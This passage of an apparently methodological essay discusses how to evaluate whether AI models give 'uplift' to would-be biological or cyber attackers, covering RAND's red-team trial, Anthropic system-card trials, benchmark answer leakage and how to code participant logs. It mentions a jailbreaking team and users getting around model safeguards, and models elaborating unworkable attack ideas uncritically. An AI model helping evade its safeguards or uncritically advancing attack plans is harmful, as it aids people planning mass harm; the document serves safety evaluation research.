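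Researchers can also map the participant's path to a published stage model, which divides an attack into steps or tactics. The best-known example in cybersecurity is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used. For biology, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) calls for tests of AI models based on a "task structure framework", which would cover the key elements a user needs for success. Researchers could also use such a framework to classify log entries, then count the stages a participant worked on and how often they returned to an earlier one.

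Participants can cover a stage without any competence. A chatbot can write a plan with a heading for every stage in under a minute, and the participant who asked for it would match the model of attack stages perfectly. A capable attacker might match it badly, for example by buying something when the model has a stage for making it.

The remaining method compares participants' paths with documented attacks or with how professionals work. Documented biological attacks are scarce. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports 36 among the 209,706 terrorist attacks that the Global Terrorism Database lists over 50 years. That is 0.017%, although the paper gives 0.0001%. These attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, so they offer little guidance on how a capable attacker would work, and most happened before modern chatbots existed.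 Professionals are easier to observe, but they have training and habits that a novice attacker lacks.

### RAND's red teams

Mouton, Lucas and Guest's report for RAND describes an early uplift trial in which people played attackers. Twelve teams of three researchers each planned a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. The attacker was a doomsday cult in one scenario and a private military company in another. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two AI models. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of AI. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

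Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, discussed their disagreements over two days and then scored again. The main measure combined the two kinds of expertise:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 3 for both biology and logistics gets a viability score of 3, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2. So teams could not make up for hopeless biology with good logistics.

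Experts gave the plans from teams with AI an average score of 3.30 and the plans from teams without it 3.52. Mouton and colleagues report a p-value of 0.64, and their figures imply a 95% interval of about −1.2 to 0.8 points for the effect of AI. No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score on RAND's scale. Nobody systematically rated how the teams developed their plans, and the evidence on that comes from chat logs and interviews with the teams.

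Those records help explain the null result. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it reported going back to ordinary web searches. A member of one team found it "hard to even use as a research assistant". The other model answered more freely, but its users spent time getting around its safeguards and checking its claims. The lowest-scoring of the twelve teams (1.98) had been pleased with this model's information.

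A sensible attacker would go back to a search engine after a refusal, but would probably also try a different model. RAND's teams could not, because each had access to only one. They also had to use only English-language sources and could not use the dark web or printed books. The trial therefore tested how much two particular models with their safeguards on would help people working under those limits. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test models without safeguards, and that their participants may have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers accurately.

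One of the control teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, whereas a real attacker who disliked a goal would choose another one. This team scored lowest of the four control teams, and Mouton and colleagues suggest that its score may be related to the dispute. Without that scenario, the AI teams' deficit would grow from 0.22 points to about 0.57. With only nine teams left, the larger deficit could still easily be due to chance, but the change shows how much one team's unusual approach can affect the result of a trial this small.

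### A high score that the logs reinterpreted

When RAND saw how much trouble teams were having with refusals, it added a team skilled at jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safety rules. Its members had little background in biology or operations, yet their plan scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 in the study. The ordinary team with the same scenario and model scored 3.24. The scores alone can't establish whether the two-point difference came from dangerous help that the team got by jailbreaking.

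After studying the chat logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues concluded that its jailbreaking skill had not influenced its performance. They attributed the biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers during the exercise, and found that the team had not relied on the model for the central tactics of its plan either. The score is therefore a warning about what diligent readers can do with the published literature, rather than about AI models.

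The evidence against jailbreaking is fairly good, because the team could reach its model only through RAND's own chat interface, so the logs should contain all of the model's responses. The evidence for reading is weaker, because it rests partly on the members' own account and RAND had no similar team without AI for comparison. The model might also have helped the members understand the papers, even if it supplied none of the main ideas.

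This team's score is also less reliable than the others. The team finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they held no formal discussion. Formal discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would put this team at about 4.7, below the best ordinary team (5.11) but still well above the control team in its own scenario (3.57).

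According to RAND's report, the papers were about biology, although Walsh (2024) describes them in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as being about language models. The difference matters because if the team had succeeded by reading about language models, its skill with AI would still be a good explanation for the score.

Two further teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or AI. Both had AI access, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15. Mouton and colleagues conclude that a team's composition seems to matter more than its access to AI. An uplift trial therefore needs participants who resemble the attacker it is meant to represent, because a mismatch can affect the result more than access to AI does.

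### Plan errors in Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has run a series of similar trials and describes them in its system cards, the testing reports it publishes with new models. In one trial, reported in the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group averaged 25% on the marking scheme and the group using Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, but every participant made at least one critical error.

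Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these results in a footnote as an important update to RAND's null result, and notes that models had improved a lot since 2023. Better models are a likely reason for the difference, but there are other possible reasons. Only RAND's teams had to deal with refusals, and the two trials used different tasks and marking schemes.

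A critical error in a written plan may not stop an attacker. Someone carrying out the plan would see a step fail, return to the AI and ask what went wrong. Participants in a written trial never get that feedback, so the final error count measures only the mistakes they missed on paper. Anthropic lists persistence among the real-world factors that such trials leave out, along with access to materials and hands-on skill.

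In a trial reported in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for users of an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview working alone, with a wider set of tools, averaged 4.0. The comparison is rough because there were so few attempts, but it gives no sign that the biologists caught many errors the model would have left in.

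In a separate trial for the same card, ten biologists developed plans for a catastrophic biological attack. The graders noticed cases in which a participant proposed an unworkable idea and the model elaborated on it without challenging the premise. A chat log would show whether an error came from the participant or the model, which the finished plan alone does not. The source matters for assessing the threat, because a better model might correct a user's bad idea, while a better-informed user might reject a bad idea from the model.

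For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic assembled five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a heavy user of AI. All five chose the same broad class of biological agent, and every plan had critical gaps. The teams may have converged because the model steered them, or because the published literature or the task itself favours that choice. In the card for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model tended to converge on the same design however people prompted it, which gives some support to the steering explanation. Timestamps could test this better by showing whether the model or a team member first suggested the choice. Teams without AI would also help, because the model could not have steered them.

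The Mythos 5.1 card also reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught errors more often, while users who didn't tended to carry the errors forward. The model's early plans were too optimistic, but it revised them readily when someone objected. This suggests that logging how often people questioned an answer might predict the quality of their plans better than counting their prompts. These observations come from red-teaming exercises rather than a controlled trial, and Anthropic gives no figures for them. In general, the cards describe errors in finished plans and remarks by graders and reviewers, but they don't report any systematic coding of participants' chats.

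### Recording professional hackers

Cybersecurity researchers have much better records of how skilled people attack. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues observed 132 professional red-teamers, who are paid to find weaknesses in clients' networks by attacking them. The study, which did not involve AI, tested whether decoy machines, and warnings about decoys, slow attackers down. Each participant spent two days attacking simulated company networks of 50 machines, to which the researchers sometimes added 50 decoys.

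The researchers recorded every participant's keystrokes, screen, typed commands and network traffic, and asked participants to log their findings in a chat program as they worked. The screen video alone came to 1,537 gigabytes. The decoys also produced logs, which distinguished a single contact from a scan of many machines or a login attempt. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* (2023), a dissertation from the Naval Postgraduate School, later analysed the traffic with a purpose-built tool based on network graphs.

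Hacking contests usually take the form of "capture the flag", in which players search for hidden pieces of text that prove they have broken in. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues left the flags out because they feared that flags would motivate participants in the wrong way and might reveal which machines were decoys. As a result, participants had no clear sign that they had finished, and the researchers found the data harder to code. *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* (2019), another publication from the project, argues that such contests are not enough to measure how attackers think and perform. Designers of uplift trials face the same choice, since a visible target makes scoring easy but encourages participants to pursue it instead of behaving like real attackers.

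Even these professionals worked in unusual conditions. Most normally work in groups of two or three and spend a week or two on an attack, but in the study they worked alone and had one day per network. They could not use proprietary tools, and the network had no real users, so it lacked the mess and bad habits found in a real office. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues say it is unknown how far their results apply to other kinds of attacker.

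A cyber uplift trial that logs commands could still use such recordings as a benchmark. Researchers could measure how long people explore a network before first trying to break in, how soon they leave a dead end, and whether they return to it after learning something new. The researchers could then compare whether novices with AI work more like professionals than novices without it do. To do this, they would need to separate a novice's own commands from an AI agent's. If an agent types the commands, a professional-looking log is evidence of the agent's strategy, and the novice may have contributed only the opening request.

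### No reliable record of real attackers

None of these methods can be checked against a reliable record of how real attackers behave. An expert who judges a participant's path realistic is therefore comparing it with their own idea of an attacker. AI companies have part of such a record because they monitor their services for misuse, but it covers only the people they catch, and they can't always tell a dangerous user from a curious one.

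Participants also differ from attackers in motive. They are mostly law-abiding and paid, and the worst that can happen to them is a low score. The usual worry is that they give up too easily, which would make a trial understate the danger if persistent users get more out of AI. But someone planning a crime may avoid asking a chatbot the most useful questions, because the company might report them or the police might later read the chats. Participants know they can ask anything. A trial could therefore overstate how much attackers would get from a commercial AI service, though this matters less for models that people can run on their own computers.

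Logs can show that a participant did not work the way a real attacker would, even if they can't confirm that a participant did. Researchers don't need a complete theory of terrorism to see that someone who stopped work at the first refusal, with a day and a half left, or who spent the time disputing the assignment, did not behave like a person determined to succeed. They can write rules for such cases in advance and apply them to both arms of the trial.

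These rules should cover effort and resources but not skill, because real attackers can be incompetent. Mouton and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose attempts to make a biological weapon failed because its members didn't understand the bacterium they were using. If experts had read that group's logs, they might well have called its path unrealistic.

If some participants worked in ways that are implausible for a real attacker, researchers should keep them in the main analysis, because dropping them could make the arms less comparable, but should interpret the result differently. Suppose an AI arm of 30 people does no better than its control arm, and researchers find in the logs that 12 of the 30 never went back to the AI after its first refusal. The result is still a fair estimate of how access affected these participants, but it is poor evidence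 about an attacker who would rephrase the question. The researchers could test that case by repeating the trial with refusals switched off. This objection to the null result would be much weaker if only one person had stopped at a refusal.

### When the design chooses the route

The logs don't record some decisions a real attacker would have to make, because the researchers made them before the trial began. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory from the first day. They never had to find premises, raise money or order materials without arousing suspicion, so the trial could not test whether AI helps with any of that. The researchers also chose the five tasks and released each one on a set date, so participants didn't decide what to make.

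Hong and colleagues designed the trial to simulate a novice learning laboratory skills without outside help, and these choices suit that purpose. Participants still had to work out how to do each task, which materials they needed and what to do when something failed. Their logs can therefore provide evidence about how they learned a technique and dealt with problems, but not about whether a real attacker would have chosen that technique.

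Teams in RAND's trial had more freedom. One of the AI teams planned around a difficulty by proposing to outsource part of the biology and put its effort into the rest of the plan, which earned the second-highest score in the study (5.11). Active Site's participants could not do this. If real attackers tend to avoid the hardest laboratory steps, a low completion rate in the laboratory will make an attack look harder than it is.

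Fixing the route participants take can also raise or lower the measured difference between the arms. Active Site blocked email and messaging and let participants read online forums but not post on them, so the control arm couldn't ask a knowledgeable stranger for help, as an attacker without AI might. That probably made AI look more useful than it would be to someone with other people to ask. Supplying the laboratory and dividing up the tasks may have had the opposite effect, because this removed much of the planning, which may be where a chatbot helps most.

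Researchers have good reasons to set the route in advance. If every participant chose a different one, graders would struggle to compare the results, and a trial that let novices buy their own biological materials would be neither safe nor legal. A quick compromise would be to add a planning exercise before the laboratory work. Participants in both arms could spend a few hours planning how to reach a harmless goal of similar difficulty, with an imaginary budget and no list of tasks. Researchers could then see from their chat logs and searches which routes people choose with and without AI, and how often they choose the one the trial then assigns.

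## Did participants take shortcuts that only the trial allowed?

Participants in a trial can sometimes raise their scores by eliminating multiple-choice options or finding the answer key online. These are trial-specific shortcuts because they wouldn't help someone planning a real attack, who has no list of possible answers and no answer key. Pasting a question into a chatbot doesn't count as a shortcut, because an attacker can do that too.

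Participants can break a trial's rules without taking a shortcut that only the trial allowed. Active Site forbade its participants to study at home, but an attacker could do so, which means a participant who read about cell culture at home broke a rule without taking such a shortcut. The same is true of control participants who secretly used AI. Working backwards from the answer options breaks no rule, but part of the resulting score then reflects a method that isn't available outside the trial.

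Some shortcuts depend only partly on the trial. A participant might paste a whole multiple-choice question into an AI. An attacker could ask the same question but could not supply the answer options. Researchers would have to separate the effect of the options from that of the question to know how much the AI contributed.

### Questions with answers online

Zhang and colleagues gave each question set a code name to make cheating harder. This kept participants from searching for a set by its title, but they could still search for the wording of a question. A few participants found questions posted in full online. These came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a public collection of very hard questions from many fields, and LAB-Bench, a public set on practical biology research.

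The researchers stopped collecting HLE data early and gathered more on the other sets. They kept LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions. They asked participants not to look at the answers, and are confident that they complied because hourly pay gave them little reason to cheat, but browser histories would have been better evidence of compliance.

Leaked answers can't explain the trial's main result. Some of the largest gains came on question sets whose answers had not been released. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the control arm scored 5.1% and the AI arm 27.7%.

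Leaked answers might explain why novices with AI beat models working alone on HLE. Models alone generally did better, and HLE was the main exception. The novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and models working together may be especially valuable on open-ended questions. But the models alone answered from a single prompt, while participants could search the web, where some found HLE questions. The trial used only 18 HLE questions, and 27.8% matches five right answers, so two leaked answers would be enough to account for the novices' lead.

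A participant may also benefit from a leaked answer without knowing it, because an AI that searches the web can find the answer for them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a widely copied set of medical exam questions. For 60 of them, Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer. Participants in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial used Gemini Deep Research on 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI, and the researchers did not log it automatically. It probably found leaked answers to far fewer of the trial's questions, since most were much less widely copied than MedQA's.

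The direction of the bias depends on who finds the leaked answers. If everyone in both arms finds the answer to a question, that question shows no uplift, so the trial understates what AI can do. If the AI arm's tools find leaked answers that control participants miss, the trial overstates it. Control participants may also find more answer keys than the AI arm, because they spend more of their time on search engines, and the trial would then understate it.

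### Working from the answer options

On a question about human pathogens, one control participant said they focused mostly on the answer choices rather than the scenario so they could use the process of elimination. They found this much easier than looking for the correct choice. An attacker trying to work out why their cells keep dying has no list of possible causes to eliminate from.

How much elimination helps depends on the question format. With four options and one right answer, a guess succeeds 25% of the time, and ruling out two wrong options raises that to 50%. In three of Zhang and colleagues' question sets, participants instead had to pick every correct statement from a list. Five statements have 32 combinations of true and false, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. Working out whether two of the statements are true raises that to 12.5%.

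Participants in the AI arm also used the answer options. One had the AI write out a laboratory procedure, checked which options appeared in it, and asked for facts that would rule out others. Another noticed that the models answered an HLE question differently depending on whether they were given the options.

When control participants rule out wrong answers by elimination, uplift looks smaller, but this bias can't be large on the Virology Capabilities Test. The control arm scored only 5.1%, so elimination can't have added more than about five points. The AI arm scored 27.7%, so its score could be inflated by much more. A model that picks the right statements from a list might not produce them unprompted, in which case the trial overstates how much it would help an attacker who has a problem but no list of possible answers.

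To check whether the answer options mattered, researchers could delete them from the participants' logged prompts and rerun the prompts on the same models, without recruiting anyone. If the models' answers still contained the right statements, the options had mattered little.

### The paper everyone received

In the long virology task, the researchers provided a shortcut by giving participants in both arms up to two hours at the start to read the published paper that describes the genetic system behind the task. An attacker could also find this paper, but would first have to know to look for it. The control arm scored 58.2% and the AI arm 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

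Two details support Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that the paper left less for the AI to do. Models attempting the task alone, without the paper, consistently found appropriate literature, so the AI could probably have done that part for novices. A control participant also wrote that AI seemed less necessary than in other tasks because there was no information to retrieve or summarise.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The task had few participants, and some models refused to help with it. The AI arm did significantly better on one of the six parts, while the control arm did better on three, a mixed pattern that the overall scores don't show. The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the last part, but this affected both arms and mainly complicates the comparison with the models' scores.

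If the explanation is right, the result understates uplift for an attacker starting from nothing, but it may be about right for one who already has the paper. A future trial could give the paper to a random half of each arm. If AI helped only the participants without the paper, it helped by finding the literature.

### Writing for the grader

When participants write plans rather than choose options, they can raise their marks by writing what the grader seems to want. In a chapter of Ercikan and Pellegrino's book, Isaac Bejar calls this a construct-irrelevant response strategy, a way to raise a score without having more of the skill the test is supposed to measure.

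Such strategies don't always work. Bejar and colleagues took essays from a graduate admissions test and replaced 5% of the words with longer, rarer ones to try to fool a computer grader. Weak essays had a 10% to 15% chance of gaining at least one point on a six-point scale, but strong essays had a chance of losing one that reached almost 30%. In another study, they looked at filler that sounds like argument but doesn't address the question, and concluded that trained human graders had learned to handle it.

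In an uplift trial, this shortcut will usually favour the AI arm and overstate uplift, because a chatbot can produce polished text on request. Zhang and colleagues found that people with AI wrote notes and other free-text responses that were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists, but were slightly less clear. These differences couldn't affect their multiple-choice scores, but might have affected marks for a written plan. Researchers could test for this by adding headings and padding to some finished plans and having graders mark both versions. They should choose the padding carefully, since a novice may follow a well-organised plan more easily.

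### Signs of a shortcut in the records

Each of the following signals can point to a shortcut, but each also has an innocent explanation. The thresholds are only examples.

| Signal | Records needed | Possible rule | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to a page containing the answer | Browser history and a saved copy of the page | The page contains most of the question's wording and the correct answer | The participant searched for a phrase from the question and left without seeing the answer |
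| Correct answer before opening any relevant source | Dated answers, browser history and chat log | The first recorded answer is right, with no related search, page or prompt before it | Prior knowledge or a lucky guess |
| Large paste with no reading time | Keystroke and window-focus records | More than 500 characters pasted within ten seconds of opening the source | The participant pasted first and read the text in the document, or had read it earlier |
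| Edits aimed at the grader | Chat log and document history | A prompt asks for a higher mark, or late edits add length without new content | The participant was tidying the text, or the instructions asked for a particular format |

For the first signal, researchers could adapt Wang and colleagues' methods for AI agents, which distinguish three levels of leakage. At the mildest level, a search result's address points to a site that hosts test questions. At the second, a page contains the question's wording or its source but not the answer. Wang and colleagues detect this by finding the longest run of text that the page shares with the question and dividing its length by the question's length. If a page repeats 320 consecutive characters of a 400-character question, the overlap is 80%. At the most serious level, a page reveals the answer. A language model judges whether this has happened,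 and on one question set it caught 83% of the cases that human annotators had identified and raised no false alarms.

A suspicious address in the search results is weak evidence on its own that an agent saw the answer. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the AI agent Tongyi Deep Research attempted 149 biomedical questions from HLE. Its search results included a suspicious address for 72 of them, but it opened a page that gave away the answer for only three. It scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions without a suspicious address. Wang and colleagues' estimate that leaks inflate HLE scores by up to 4% appears to come from this difference. Excluding just the three questions with exposed answers would lower the score only to 23.3%. On MedQA, the agent did worse on the questions with suspicious addresses, so excluding those would have raised its score.

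A correct answer without any research means little when guessing is easy. A participant who guesses on four-option questions has a one-in-four chance of being right each time, but would get at least eight out of ten right only about once in 2,400 attempts, so a run like that is worth investigating. Zhang and colleagues' half-hourly best guesses could support this check, although a participant can find an answer and enter it within the first half hour. In the AI arm, researchers would also need a record of the pages the AI opened, because the participant's browser history wouldn't include them.

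A large paste shows only that text was entered quickly, so researchers need to trace where the text came from before they decide how to treat it. An attacker could get the same text from a chatbot, so the quality of chatbot output is part of what the trial should measure. But copying from an answer key is a shortcut that only the trial allowed, however carefully the participant read the text.

### Rescoring without the affected questions

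When researchers find a shortcut, they can recalculate the result without the questions it affected. This is a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a conclusion depends on a particular choice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires sensitivity analyses, though not this one specifically.

In an invented trial, 30 people with AI and 30 without it each answer the same 20 questions. The researchers then discover that four of the questions are online with their answers. Each arm gave 120 answers to those four questions. The records show that a participant or their AI tool opened one of the pages before 70 of the answers in the AI arm and 10 in the control arm. All 80 of those answers were correct.

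| Scoring | AI arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 questions | 312 of 600 (52%) | 204 of 600 (34%) | 18 points |
| Without the four leaked questions | 216 of 480 (45%) | 168 of 480 (35%) | 10 points |
| All 20 questions, with the 80 answers marked wrong | 242 of 600 (40%) | 194 of 600 (32%) | 8 points |

The researchers should report the first two results together, for example: "AI raised scores by 18 percentage points on all questions and by 10 points after we removed four questions whose answers were online." If participants' scores typically vary by about 15 points within each arm, the 95% intervals are roughly 10 to 26 points and 2 to 18 points. The results still support the conclusion that AI helped, but the estimated benefit falls by almost half.

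The second row removes the four questions for everyone, including people who never saw a leaked answer. This keeps the comparison between the randomised arms fair even if the researchers detect shortcuts better in one arm, as they may when they have full chat logs for the AI arm but only browser histories for the control arm. Removing only the 80 flagged answers would be riskier, because the people who found the answer pages may be unusually diligent or unusually stuck.

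The last row is a deliberately harsh check. It assumes that nobody with access to a leaked answer would have got the question right without it, which is probably too pessimistic.

Rescoring without the four questions removes the leak but also changes what the trial measures. If those questions were about obscure facts, AI might have legitimately helped with them more than with the others, and the 10-point result would leave that help out. The researchers should therefore write the rule for removing questions before they see the scores, and describe the questions they removed.

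In a trial with a single task, researchers can't exclude a question affected by shortcuts and rely on the others. All 20 participants in Reflection's trial worked on the same virus-reconstruction plan. Eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 and nine of the ten using Beam scored zero, so the averages of 6.6 and 0.4 came from three submissions. Nothing suggests that any of the three involved a shortcut. But if the higher-scoring of the two Kimi users who scored above zero had taken one, changing that score to zero would have cut the Kimi average by at least half.

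### Designing shortcuts out

Preventing a shortcut is better than correcting for it afterwards. Wang and colleagues recommend private or newly generated questions, and isolated environments where an AI can't reach the answers. In an uplift trial, however, cutting participants off from the web would also remove legitimate sources that an attacker could use. Blocking only the pages that contain the questions would do less harm, and researchers could use a network log to check whether the block worked.

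Active Site had participants do the work, which left few answer options to choose from. Hong and colleagues put irrelevant reagents in the inventory, which made guessing harder. The request log shows whether a participant chose a few suitable materials or requested one after another until something worked.

Some tasks still offered only a narrow choice. To measure RNA, participants had to pick the right pair of primers (short pieces of DNA that mark the stretch to be copied) from three candidates. A guess would be right a third of the time, and participants had unlimited attempts. Outside the trial, they would have to find or design the primers themselves. Both arms had this shortcut, so if AI is good at choosing primers, the short list probably made it look less useful. The log could show that a participant had tried all three pairs, but not whether a correct first choice was a guess.

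No log could verify that participants obeyed the ban on studying outside sessions. Active Site's monitoring stopped when participants went home, and the adherence question published by Hong and colleagues covers AI tools, not reading or watching videos at home. A participant who searched fruitlessly one day and requested the right reagents immediately the next morning might have studied overnight, or might only have thought about the problem. Browser records could be more useful for checking the ban on posting in online forums, but only on the study's own devices.

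Bejar recommends that designers of automated graders look for weaknesses early, while they can still change the design. Researchers could do the same for an uplift trial by paying a few people with no biology training to get the highest score they can by any means except using AI. If these people do well without learning any biology, the researchers can replace the questions or change the marking scheme before recruiting anyone else.

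## How are recordings and logs turned into codes?

Researchers can use a simple rule to find a large paste or a visit to an answer page, but they need judgement for most questions about how people worked, such as whether a participant questioned the AI's advice or just asked it to repeat itself. They answer these questions by coding the record. They divide it into segments, such as single chat messages or stretches of video, and give each segment one or more codes from a codebook, a written list of codes with definitions and rules. They can then count the codes and compare the arms.

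### Where the method comes from

Psychologists developed this method to study what people say while solving problems. Many of their colleagues distrusted these statements because people often explain their own behaviour wrongly. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that researchers should treat the statements as behaviour to be explained, like response times or eye movements, rather than as a direct view of the mind. If someone is asked whether she broke a problem into subgoals, a yes is weak evidence because she could say it without remembering anything. Her answer is stronger evidence if she names particular subgoals that fit the moves she made, since that would be much harder to explain if she hadn't used them.

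The timing of people's reports also matters. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people stated a rule for sorting cards before placing each card, and they departed from what they had said on only 11 of 34,408 trials. Reports are less trustworthy when researchers wait until the end of a long session and ask a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?", because people then tend to infer what they must have done instead of remembering it. Ericsson and Simon also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a record of what people say is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it leaves out.

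People write prompts to get something from the model, not to describe their thoughts, so a chat log isn't a think-aloud record. A coder can be fairly sure that a participant asked for a complete protocol, but can only guess whether she asked because she was lost or in a hurry.

### Building a codebook

Researchers should start with the claim they want to test, because it determines which codes they need. For example, to test whether the AI arm did no better because participants accepted wrong advice without checking it, they need to code whether each piece of advice was wrong, whether the participant checked it and whether the participant used it.

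Next, researchers choose how to divide the record into segments. Suppose a participant asks for a procedure, the model refuses, she rewords the request and the model answers. If each message is a segment, the coder records a refusal and an answer. If the whole exchange is one segment, often called an episode, the coder can record that she got past a refusal. If the Coder cuts the record into ten-second slices, most of them will show her reading. Time slices suit questions about how long people spent on something, and episodes are better for studying strategy. Two coders may disagree about where an episode ends, so it helps to fix the boundaries before anyone assigns codes.

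Researchers can derive codes from theory or from the data. Jacqueline Leighton's chapter in Ercikan and Pellegrino's book illustrates the first approach with a school algebra problem. Before interviewing pupils, researchers write down the steps they expect: identify the problem, identify what is known, make a plan, carry it out and verify the answer. Raters then score how well each pupil's statements match each step, from 0 for no match to 2 for a full match. In the second approach, researchers read the records first and build codes from what they find. METR did this with its developers' written notes, grouping excerpts and revising the groups until the themes stopped changing.

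Codes drawn from theory can miss unexpected behaviour, such as participants asking the model to write their progress reports. If researchers develop codes from the data instead, the codes can fit one set of participants too closely, and a researcher who already knows the scores may notice only the patterns that explain them. Researchers running an uplift trial could reasonably start with codes from theory and add to them during a pilot.

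Each code then needs a definition and rules for what to include and exclude. A code for checking the AI's advice might include looking up a temperature the model gave, but exclude asking the same model whether it is sure, since the model could repeat its mistake. Researchers also have to decide whether a segment can have several codes and, if it can't, set a rule for choosing one.

In the pilot, two or more people independently code a small sample from both arms, compare their results and rewrite the rules that caused disagreement. They then test the new rules on different records, because they have already discussed the first ones. Once the rules stop changing, the researchers freeze the codebook and use it to code all the records, including those from the pilot. Changing a rule halfway through would make the same code mean different things in early and late records. The researchers should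 also freeze the codebook before comparing the arms.

### Hiding the arm and the outcome from coders

Ideally, coders don't know which arm a participant was in or how well she did, because their expectations can bias the codes. Suppose participants in both arms check 30% of the claims they read, but a coder who expects AI users to be careless misses three in ten of the AI arm's checks and one in ten of the control arm's. The coded rates will then be 21% for the AI arm and 27% for the control arm.

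Researchers can usually hide outcomes from coders by keeping scores out of the coders' files. They could blur the chat window in screen recordings to hide the trial arm, but that would remove much of what coders need to see, and the large blurred rectangle would still reveal the arm.

Partial blinding can still help. Coders can judge web searches, notebook entries and requests for materials without seeing any chats. Software can remove names and shuffle segments from all participants together, so that a coder's impression of a participant from one segment is less likely to affect how they code her others. For codes that need the chat, researchers can at least avoid telling coders which result the researchers hope for. To test the blinding, they can ask coders to guess the arm for each supposedly blinded segment. If each arm contributes the same number of segments, coders who guess 90 out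 of 100 correctly aren't blinded.

Zhang and colleagues call their coding condition-blind. Their coder was a language model, and the blinding apparently consisted of not telling it which arm each text came from. But many of the texts reveal the arm. One control participant wrote that LLMs "would have been hugely helpful here", and people in the AI arm said which models they had used.

METR's published instructions for labellers don't mention hiding whether the developer was allowed to use AI, and they state that METR particularly wants to understand how developers use AI. Knowing the condition would make little difference when a labeller times an obvious wait for the AI's output, but it could matter when the screen is still and the labeller has to choose between "thinking" and "paused". A labeller who believes that AI makes people lazy might choose "paused" more often for developers using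 AI. The finding that developers were idle for more of the time when they could use AI depends partly on such choices.

### METR's activity labels

METR's codebook describes what a developer is doing at each moment. Labellers watched a video, noted when each activity started and stopped, and labelled each stretch. The resolution of about ten seconds is therefore the precision expected of those start and stop times, not the length of fixed video segments. METR accepted errors of a few seconds but asked labellers to avoid errors of ten seconds or more. It also required labellers to know how to program and to have used Cursor's AI features, since someone without that experience might not recognise what was on the screen.

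The instructions list 28 activity labels, such as reading code, writing tests, compiling and asking teammates questions. Becker and colleagues report results for 27 categories, so they must have merged or dropped some labels. Labellers could mark a stretch of video "unknown", which is better than forcing a guess. They could also propose new labels as they worked. This suits exploratory research, but a label added at the sixtieth video would be missing from the first 59 unless someone relabelled them.

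Programmers constantly switch between reading and writing code, so METR gave labellers a rule for combining the two. A stretch counts as writing if the developer writes for more than half of it, and reading gets its own label only if it lasts about 30 seconds. If a developer alternates between 40 seconds of writing and 20 seconds of reading for an hour, the labeller records an hour of writing and no reading, although the developer read for 20 minutes. The data for these two activities are therefore much coarser than ten seconds.

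METR divided AI use into writing a prompt, waiting, reading the output, accepting it, rejecting it and cleaning it up. If a developer accepts the AI's code and then fixes the spacing or makes small improvements, the labeller records clean-up rather than writing code. Without this rule, time spent repairing the AI's work would be counted as ordinary programming, and the AI would seem to need less correction than it did. The rule is harder to apply when a developer accepts fifty lines, rewrites twenty and adds ten. METR treats the AI's code as accepted if the developer keeps "the bulk" of it, but doesn't define "the bulk".

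Labellers also had to check what the developer later did with the output. They recorded it as taken only if the developer didn't abandon it later, and as rejected if the developer accepted it and then went back to the earlier version. This is more informative than counting clicks on an "accept" button, but it prevents METR from shuffling short segments, because labellers have to see what happens next to label each one correctly.

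Separate columns record why the developer used the AI, which model they used and whether they reached it through Cursor or a website. The instructions suggest eight purposes, including fixing a bug, searching the code and asking a general question. Using separate columns keeps the list of activities short, since combining six stages of AI use with eight purposes would require 48 labels. But none of the columns records how well the developer used the AI, so a labeller can record that a developer read its output for a minute but not whether they noticed the bug in it.

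### Scale AI and SecureBio's yes-or-no codes

Zhang and colleagues used 21 yes-or-no codes, and several could apply to the same piece of writing. Seven concern interaction with AI, five concern research and explanation, four concern planning and the quality of the work, and five concern emotions such as confusion and confidence.

Every code has a definition, examples of what to include and a note on what to exclude, which makes the codebook more systematic than METR's. The code "direct answer request" covers pasting the question into a model but not asking for an explanation. "Verification of LLM output" applies when participants say they cross-checked a model's output, but not when they only doubt it. Major and minor error correction have separate codes. The results also include a code for refusals by the model, which the published codebook doesn't define.

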